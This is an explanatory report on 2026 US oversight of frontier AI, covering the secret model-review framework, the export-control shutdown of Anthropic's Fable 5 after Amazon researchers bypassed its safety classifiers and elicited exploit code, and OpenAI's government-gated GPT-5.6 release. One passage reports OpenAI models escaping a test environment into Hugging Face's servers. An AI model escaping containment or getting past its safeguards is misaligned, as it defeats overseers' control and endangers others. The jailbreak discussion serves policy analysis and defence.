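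The order gives the US government access to models before other trusted partners, but it does not call this access exclusive or state whether an ally could be a partner. This omission matters to UK AISI, which has tested American models before release. When Axios sought comment, the European Union declined and Britain did not respond.

### The case for secrecy and the reply

The White House has given little explanation. A White House official told Axios that although some documents are unclassified, the government need not "broadcast them to everyone." TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reports that the White House has also argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret.

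Keeping the benchmark secret is reasonable. A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid the label, and a published threshold might show hostile governments what the NSA considers dangerous. But Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) points out that the order classifies only the benchmarking. The group wants the text of the framework, the names of the companies taking part, the terms on which they do so, and the criteria for choosing who gets early access. It is not asking for the tests or the threshold. The White House has already shown the framework to companies that compete with one another, so it is hard to see how all of this could be too sensitive to publish.

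Critics mainly worry about favouritism. If the criteria are not public, excluded companies cannot find out why they were left out, and Congress cannot tell whether a trusted partner was chosen for its security work or its political connections. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which an administration gives one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refuses the other's. The public would have no way of finding out if this happened, though the Center has no evidence that it has.

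Secrecy can also get in the way of safety research. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By late August, OpenAI had published a 37-page report on the incident, and two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own analysis. Protect Democracy contrasts this with the government's review, saying that outside researchers cannot learn whether the review tests for such behaviour or conflicts with the fixes they are working on. Some people inside the labs may not know either, since most lab staff lack security clearances, as the commentator quoted on LessWrong noted.

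### Can a voluntary scheme become compulsory?

No law requires a lab to join, and the order sets no penalty for staying out. But the law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary schemes tend to "harden into de facto standards of care" once most of an industry takes part. A standard of care is the level of caution a court expects of a sensible company when someone sues it for negligence. If a lab skipped the review and criminals used its model to rob a bank, the bank's lawyers could ask why the lab refused a test that its competitors had accepted.

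The firm offers only modest support for this prediction. It cites a Californian certification scheme for companies that sell AI to the state, and expects the scheme to influence the wider market. That is evidence about what customers come to demand, but it doesn't show what a court would decide. The risk of losing federal business is clearer and already gives labs a reason to accept CAISI's tests.

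Other critics think the scheme was compulsory from the start. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, called it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". By the time the post appeared on 26 June, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. The post adds that nobody, including the administration, knew what a lab had to do to get approval. The Center for American Progress agrees that the scheme amounted to licensing, and infers from the timing that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

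The inference is plausible, but both events took place before the framework was finished, and the government used export controls in one case and a request in the other. The events are better evidence that officials were willing to intervene than that the framework binds anyone. A lab would have had reason to fear export controls even if Trump had never signed the order.

Large labs may also join because, as Just Security argues, they gain official standing as trusted partners and a say in rules that may hold back their competitors. On the day of the order, OpenAI published a policy paper, and one of its executives told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems. If other labs come to want the same, Congress could turn the voluntary scheme into law with the industry's support.

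The benchmark would make that easier. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* welcomes it as a basis for a workable mandatory system, because any such system needs a way to measure when a model has become dangerous. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, fears a move to such a system. He told Lennett that such open-ended orders can lead to government control over other aspects of AI, including what models may say. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans.

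The best evidence that the scheme is voluntary would be a lab releasing a covered model without the review and suffering no retaliation. Outsiders would probably not recognise such a case while the government keeps the names of the participants and the covered models secret.

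## Why did the United States make Anthropic withdraw two models?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two new models offline. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards on one of them, Claude Fable 5, and officials feared that foreign adversaries could use it for cyberattacks. The department used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, because it had no general power to recall an unsafe AI model.

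### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic and the administration were already on bad terms after a dispute over the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's models. In the spring they also fell out over foreign access to an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic was offering that model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, which helps defenders find and fix flaws in their own software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China.

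According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House first threatened Anthropic with export controls over an incident of this kind. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off the telecom firm without any such threat. The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few Glasswing partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and nobody objected. Anthropic also says officials explicitly approved the launch.

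Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 that week, found the bypass and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, which he did that day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

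The two sides give different accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. David Sacks, who still advised Trump on technology, wrote the next day that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

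Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, phoned Amodei on Trump's instructions and told him to expect a letter. It arrived at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after the 90 minutes ran out. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called back that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick confirmed that this was the goal. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

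### Why a rule about nationality shut out everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The letter did not order a recall.

Under the US Export Administration Regulations, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's home country. For example, if a company in Seattle shows controlled blueprints to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa, the law treats this as sending them to India. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals under these rules.

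The directive applied the same idea to using an AI model. It covered the engineer in Seattle, every customer abroad and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose for the company. But Lutnick's reply to Amodei indicates that officials wanted a complete shutdown too.

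Lutnick could act within a day because he used an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. The department has sent these letters fairly regularly to American chip companies, usually about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

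The legal basis was narrower than the order. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. The ban, however, applied equally to people from allied countries such as Canada and Japan. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that the military intelligence users might get hold of the models. He did not explain what they might do with them.

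### Does using a model count as an export?

A customer who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, while the model stays on servers in the United States. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, compares three things that the government might claim to control:

| What the government controls | Who is affected | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who can reach the files | Well, because the weights are the technology itself |
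| Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Foreign users who receive them | Arguably, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Doubtfully, because export controls have not traditionally covered online software |

The directive covered all use of the models, and the legal argument for applying export controls is weakest for use. The department's own past statements weaken that argument. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and the department wrote in 2016 that potential access to an item is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service that the export rules don't cover. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered such access.

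The department could reply that access to a model reveals more than access to ordinary software, because foreign labs can use it for distillation, which Anthropic itself has often complained about. Harvard Law Review disagrees, citing the rule on object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from object code, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports.

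Lawyers disagree about how serious these problems are. Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter became public, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

The legal-technology company Legion LegalTech asked a federal court on 23 June to strike down the directive, according to The Next Web (2026). It dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), so the court never ruled on whether the department had the power it used.

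### What the Amazon report showed

The Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its filters and led it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a Politico account that officials felt they had "proof" of a national security risk. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

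Anthropic disputed this from the first night. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company described the flaws as few, minor and already known, and complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The statement did not mention the exploit code, which Anthropic acknowledged on 30 June.

By then Anthropic had tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit demonstration could produce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

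Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the report down, but it has some support on this point. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. She also wrote that other frontier models would find the same bugs. Even Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the labs' frontier models.

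On Sunday 14 June, other security specialists, led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, published an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* gives the letter's title as "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". The signatories asked the government to lift the directive, arguing that other leading models had the same weakness and that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers.

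More than 40 people had signed the letter by that evening, and nearly 150 by Tuesday, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter is good evidence of what security professionals thought about the policy, but weaker evidence about the bypass, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the Amazon report.

The comparison with weaker models did not persuade officials, who worried about what else Fable 5 could do. An official told Axios that they did not consider other models a national security threat, because none passed the bar Mythos had set. Fable 5 has the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its filters, so behaviour that gets past those filters could matter more than the same behaviour in a weaker model.

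How much a way around the filters matters depends on what it lets a user do. Anthropic's filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. As a safety margin, the company sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic says the Amazon technique unblocked only requests within the margin, giving access to routine defensive work, and that no one had found a universal jailbreak.

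The Amazon demonstration alone could not settle the question, because a technique that finds easy flaws might also work on harder ones. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but the article gives no results. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case because it named the models it had compared and others could check its claim.

The bypass also does little to explain why the directive covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had given that model fewer safeguards, so people with access to Mythos 5 would have had little use for a way around Fable 5's filters. Fear of Chinese access is a better explanation, and Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports it as a reason for the controls.

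### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks were deadlocked by Tuesday. Officials were reportedly demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass. Herrera and Nolan note that many security experts consider this impossible, because every current model can be jailbroken in some way.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked what tests the department relied on, whether it had judged other models by the same standard, when it first warned Anthropic, and what the company had to do to get the controls lifted.

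Anthropic had arrived hoping to show that it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA told the company its changes were not good enough, according to the US official who spoke to Axios, and Anthropic made more. The heads of the agencies then gradually gave their approval.

On Friday 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of organisations without a licence. Reddie reports that the permission covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, so nobody had to check each user's nationality. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but returned first, presumably because officials could vet its small group of users. Fable 5 stayed offline, and Lutnick kept the right to change the terms.

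Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to a set of American organisations. Although the licence requirement had ended, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its other partners in the United States and abroad.

The main technical change was a new classifier for Fable 5, trained to recognise the behaviour described in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, but this figure does not cover other jailbreaks.

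The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for these false alarms, so outsiders cannot weigh them against the classifier's benefit. Moussouris had predicted this kind of drawback. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would only make the model less useful for defence. Programmers have to find a flaw before they can repair it, just as attackers do before they can exploit it.

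Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This does not quite fit with CAISI's rejection of the first changes. Both can be true if the safeguards were strong overall but had a specific weakness, though then the recall looks harder to justify.

### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic made four commitments to the government when it announced the return of Fable 5:

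- It will give selected government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. They can test both the models and the safeguards before broad release, with help from Anthropic's technical staff.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, tell the government about them and share its new safeguards for testing. It will also show officials its reports on security threats before publishing them, and take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws.
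- It will set up teams to work on priorities it shares with the government, and provide a significant amount of computing power for government tests and research.
- It will work with the government and other labs towards a common, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Part of this formalised what Anthropic was already doing, but the promise of early access goes further than Executive Order 14409. The order covers only hacking, whereas Anthropic's promise could also apply to a model with dangerous abilities in biology. The promise also covers the safeguards, which the order does not mention.

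Lutnick's letter of 30 June describes the bargain more briefly. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), he lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The department reserves the right to reconsider and to reimpose a licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

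Changed circumstances could mean almost anything. Spencer Fane, a law firm that is not neutral because it represented Legion LegalTech, points out that the letter sets no criteria for bringing the controls back and offers no notice, hearing or appeal. A company that breaks a promise normally loses some goodwill, but Anthropic could lose the right to sell a model, and the department would decide whether Anthropic had kept its promise.

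### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

The June dispute was partly about how serious one jailbreak was, and neither side had an agreed way to measure it. Anthropic has therefore begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | A low score means | A high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | It greatly speeds up even an expert's work |
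| Breadth | It helps with a narrow set of targets | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The attacker needs skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would get a low score for capability gain. Its breadth is harder to judge, because the public evidence covers only the flaws in the report. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for reporting jailbreaks.

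With the scale, Amazon, Anthropic and the government could have used the same terms in June, but they would probably still have disagreed. Officials compared Fable 5 with what Mythos 5 could do, whereas the first criterion would have had them compare the jailbreak with tools that people already had. A jailbreak's score would also fall as freely available models improved, even if the jailbreak still helped attackers just as much. The proposal does not specify who would decide the score if a lab and an agency disagreed.

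### Was it right to act first?

If the officials were right about the danger, waiting could have allowed a cyberattack that did lasting damage within hours, whereas Anthropic could switch a suspended model back on. For this reason, Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* says the government had a persuasive case for stopping the export before judging the technical merits. The administration also says it tried persuasion before it used the law. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have imposed the controls if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

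That argument supports a short pause better than an 18-day ban. It also depends on the suspension having removed an ability attackers could not get elsewhere, which Anthropic's tests contradict. Defenders also lost access to Mythos 5. Stamos told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research".

Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, and Amodei had argued for this power in an essay days before the directive. The company objected to the process, which it said should rest on a statute and be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

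The company is plainly right about transparency. Lutnick's letter was secret until Bloomberg published it on 16 June, and it did not give even Anthropic the details of the concern. Officials had a reason not to publish a working jailbreak, but they could have shown their evidence in confidence to Anthropic, which had to fix the problem.

The complaint about fairness is also strong. The department restricted one company without a published standard or a way to appeal, and Senator Mark Warner publicly questioned whether security was the real motive. Officials answered that only Anthropic's models had reached the level of Mythos, but they published no measurements to support this. They also accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" the June executive order, although the framework under that order did not yet exist and joining it was supposed to be voluntary.

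It is harder to judge whether the decision had a sound technical basis, because the government may have had evidence that it could not share. The ban at least ended better than it began, since CAISI and the NSA examined specific changes, rejected some and approved others. They could have done much of this before the shutdown if Anthropic had agreed to pause Fable 5 for a few days, or if the government had given the company more than 90 minutes.

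The controls applied only to Anthropic, but an official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. No published rule defined that level, so a rival lab with a stronger model nearly ready had to ask whether the requirement applied.

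## How does informal pressure delay a release?

Two weeks after the Fable 5 directive, OpenAI held back its new model, GPT-5.6, from most customers at the White House's request, though no law required it to comply.

Informal pressure is a request that a lab has no legal duty to follow, made by officials who have other powers over the lab. If the commerce secretary asks a lab to delay a model, the lab can weigh his argument as it would a professor's advice, but it also has to consider how he might use those powers if it refuses.

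The Trump administration had already tried informal pressure on a smaller scale. In April 2026 it told Anthropic that it opposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials worried about security and whether Anthropic had enough computing power. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint" and that it was still discussing the new companies with the government (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)). Selected organisations were already using Mythos by then, whereas officials stepped in before GPT-5.6 launched, which Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described as a first for an American AI company.

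### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI began on good terms with the administration. It would have preferred civilian scientists at CAISI, rather than the NSA, to oversee frontier models, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the June executive order "gets the balance right" and visited the White House the day after Trump signed it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Officials saw previews of GPT-5.6 for about a month before its launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that OpenAI thought it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect to need government approval for each customer.

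On Wednesday 24 June, Altman discussed the model with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Two White House offices, ONCD and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the request to limit the launch. Altman told his staff about the limited launch the same day. In a memo on Thursday, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", as The Information first reported.

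OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on Friday 26 June to about 20 companies, which it did not name. It sent the government a list of customers and received feedback on it. According to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI's executives could not explain how the White House made its choices. They planned to add more customers the following week, including some outside the United States.

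CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On Tuesday 7 July, a source told Axios that the company had a "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI announced the date that night (Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*). The general release came on Thursday 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch.

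Officials stepped in because they thought GPT-5.6 had hacking abilities similar to those of Mythos. OpenAI and the administration both considered the two "on par", according to CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). But the government did not apply this standard consistently. On 22 June OpenAI had updated another model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. It scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. The White House did not publicly object, as Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) pointed out. This may be because OpenAI intended the model for security companies and researchers, but officials did not say so.

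The limits also covered all three versions of GPT-5.6, though only the largest, Sol, was OpenAI's rival to Mythos. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the middle version, Terra, as performing about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. The company also reported strong gains in hacking ability for all three versions, which gave some reason for caution.

### Who decided the release date?

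OpenAI and the White House described these two weeks differently. OpenAI wrote that it had limited the preview at the government's request. It said that such a process should not "become the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. When Axios reported the government's approval, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

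The White House's reply is legally correct, because the June order rules out mandatory preclearance under its review scheme and no other rule required OpenAI to get approval for GPT-5.6. But the reply is hard to believe as a description of what happened. Altman told his staff that the government was approving customers one by one, and a company that was free to choose its customers would not have needed feedback on a list of 20. Publicly, OpenAI said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Without the partners' names or a list of anyone the officials turned down, outsiders cannot tell how much control the government exercised.

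Accounts of Lutnick's call differ too. Axios' source said Lutnick wanted to be sure the tests were complete. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that he warned Altman not to release the model without the agencies' approval. If he did give that warning, the White House's statement is misleading as well as incomplete.

OpenAI's objection also needs some qualification, because the government may not have caused the whole delay. The preview did keep the model from nearly everyone, including some people who had been testing it. Theo Browne, who runs a chatbot company, complained about losing access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). But OpenAI planned to keep human testers working through the preview, having already used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100 chip to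 search for universal jailbreaks. In its tests on two web browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. The company conceded that such tests cannot cover every way of using a model, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for "a phased release". So it might have limited access to GPT-5.6 for a few days anyway, though probably with more customers included.

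### Why a lab agrees

The two offices that made the request could not have banned GPT-5.6. But Lutnick's department could impose export controls, and had used them against Anthropic 12 days before he spoke to Altman. A lab in OpenAI's position could infer, without being told, that it might face the same controls if it refused.

Officials also influence which companies can sell to the government. Earlier in 2026 the administration labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which shut it out of federal work. By late April the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the label and use Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026).

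Officials could also offer a lab something in return for waiting. OpenAI said the government supported its plan for a broad launch, provided that the extra tests raised no concerns. This assurance was valuable to OpenAI because a competitor had just lost two models within days of launching them. Altman told his staff that a limited preview was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible.

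Rough arithmetic shows how much OpenAI's decision to agree depended on not knowing how long a ban would last. Agreeing delayed its release by 13 days, and the controls on Anthropic lasted 18. If OpenAI had cared only about lost days and had known a ban would last 18, agreeing would have made sense only if it thought refusing was at least 72% likely to lead to a ban (13 divided by 18). But on 26 June Fable 5 was still offline, and OpenAI could not know when it would return. If OpenAI expected a ban to last 90 days, a chance of about 14% would have been enough. Officials therefore gain influence by leaving the consequences of a refusal vague.

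A ban also does harm beyond the lost days, because a recall disrupts customers who already rely on the model. OpenAI had another reason to avoid a public fight. According to the Miami Herald, it had confidentially filed on 8 June to sell shares on the stock market. But the delay gave its competitors an opportunity. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI both released updated models in the week that GPT-5.6 came out.

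A source told Axios that OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before Anthropic's models went offline, so OpenAI would probably have cooperated to some extent even without the recall of Fable 5. The recall better explains why OpenAI accepted terms that it had not expected and openly disliked.

Informal pressure can also delay a release without a government request. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, argued that unexplained export controls would make labs "slow-walk new models", and compared the threat to a "Sword of Damocles" over every lab. If he is right, some delays will never become public, because labs will postpone launches before a government asks them to.

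### When a request becomes coercion

American courts have dealt with informal government pressure for decades, mostly in disputes about books, advocacy and social media. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and of the press. Officials may criticise and try to persuade, but they may not use threats to suppress speech that they could not lawfully ban.

The classic case of informal pressure is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from indecent publications. The commission could not ban anything, so it sent distributors letters that listed "objectionable" books and magazines, thanked them in advance for their "cooperation" and usually reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. One wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, received at least 35 of these notices, and a police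 officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what the firm had done. Silverstein stopped taking orders for the listed titles and collected unsold copies from shops. The state's lawyer later admitted that several of the publications were not legally obscene.

Four publishers sued and won. The court accepted that Silverstein would have broken no law by ignoring the notices, but held that his compliance "was not voluntary". It also objected that the commission listed books without first giving notice or a hearing, and that no judge reviewed its decisions.

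The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to a regulator. Maria Vullo, who supervised insurers in New York, allegedly told executives at Lloyd's of London that her department would be less interested in certain violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed. The case was at an early stage, so the court assumed the allegations were true, and it ruled unanimously that the National Rifle Association could go ahead with its claim. The court wrote that an official cannot "do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly", as quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*. A plaintiff has to describe conduct that a person could reasonably understand, in context, as a threat of government action intended to punish or suppress speech, and an offer of leniency can be as coercive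 as a threat.

*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, shows how such a claim can fail. Two states and five individuals brought the lawsuit, which FIRE, a free-speech organisation, describes as accusing the Biden administration of "jawboning", or informally pressing, social-media platforms into removing posts about COVID-19. The Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring a case, so it did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. They had not shown that particular officials caused the platforms to restrict their posts, or that this was likely to happen again. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating content and had often acted on their own judgement.

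### Could OpenAI have sued?

A lawsuit over GPT-5.6 would have had some good evidence behind it and some serious gaps:

| What a court would ask | Evidence for OpenAI | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Could the officials harm the company? | Lutnick had just used export controls against Anthropic | The request came from two White House offices, not from his department |
| Did they convey a threat? | Lutnick reportedly expected agencies to approve the model first | Reports of the call mention no penalty |
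| How did the company react? | It accepted limits it had not expected, and objected in public | Altman later called the talks "collaborative" |
| Did the officials cause the delay? | OpenAI wrote that it limited the preview at their request | OpenAI also gave its own reason for a phased release |
| Did they want to suppress speech? | Holding back a model also holds back everything it could write | Their stated concern was hacking |

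The last row would be the hardest for OpenAI because the law is unsettled on whether releasing a model counts as protected speech. In *Bantam Books*, the court said that freedom of the press covers the circulation of books as well as their publication. If a model is like a book, limiting it to 20 customers restricts its circulation. But a model can also find a flaw in a bank's software and write the code to exploit it, and a government that tries to prevent a break-in is not censoring anyone, even if the break-in relies on written instructions.

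*Vullo* suggests that the officials' purpose may matter more than whether a model is speech. Vullo argued that she had only interfered with business relationships, which express nothing, and the court answered that she had allegedly done so to suppress gun advocacy. By the same reasoning, a lab would have a much stronger case if officials delayed a model because of its political answers. Two First Amendment experts told Platformer that *Vullo* gave companies a strong legal position against that kind of pressure (*The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, 2025). Nothing reported about GPT-5.6 suggests such a motive. A lab that believed officials were punishing it for its public views could also bring a free-speech claim without proving that its model is speech. Anthropic sued the government in March 2026, and *A First Amendment Right Not To Use AI for Evil?* (Brown,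 2026) reports that the case started a wider debate about free speech for AI systems.

Even a lab with a strong claim would struggle to get a useful remedy, because courts rarely finish a case in 13 days and a judge can order little once the model is on sale. In the one reported challenge to the Fable 5 directive, the company that sued dropped its case after access returned.

Suing officials for damages is also difficult. They can claim qualified immunity, as Vullo did, which protects them unless they broke clearly established law, and the law on delaying an AI model is unclear. A lab could instead ask a court to overturn the decision under the ordinary rules for federal agencies, but courts generally review only final decisions. If no permission was "required or granted", the government can argue that it never made a final decision.

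The lab would also be suing the people who will examine its next model. In a similar situation in 1963, the Supreme Court let publishers sue because a distributor who loses a few titles has little reason to go to court, and otherwise nobody might have challenged the commission. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI was in the position of both the publishers and the distributor. It had lost the most from the delay, but it also had the most to fear from a lawsuit. Customers left off the list had less to fear, but like the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, they would have had to prove that officials, and not OpenAI, had kept them out.

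### The case for asking

The most obvious advantage of requests is speed. OpenAI launched the restricted preview two days after Altman spoke to Lutnick. A formal rule would have taken months to write, and by then the model would have been on sale or out of date. Officials could also adjust the terms as they learned more, starting with 20 companies, adding others and dropping the limits when the tests were complete.

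A request before launch also does less damage than a recall afterwards. Hardly anyone had built a product on GPT-5.6 by 26 June, and OpenAI's customers could keep using GPT-5.5. If officials had real doubts about the model, the limited preview was a much better way to address them than a sudden shutdown like that of Fable 5.

Supporters of light regulation can also argue that informal requests don't create a permanent licensing body, and that officials can stop making them. An agency with the power to approve models would need staff, rules and a budget, and it might keep requiring approval long after the original danger had passed.

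Altman was fairly positive about the experience afterwards. He said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and that government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick" (Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). He also called the government's technical abilities "impressive". This is the best public evidence that the delay achieved something, but it is weak. Altman did not describe the changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether they made the model safer, and he had good reason to be polite about officials who would see his next model.

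By Altman's own standard, the process was quick but hardly understandable, since OpenAI's executives could not explain how officials chose the customers. Nobody can judge whether it was fair without knowing which customers they chose. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, summed up the complaint as "No law. No process. No oversight" in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

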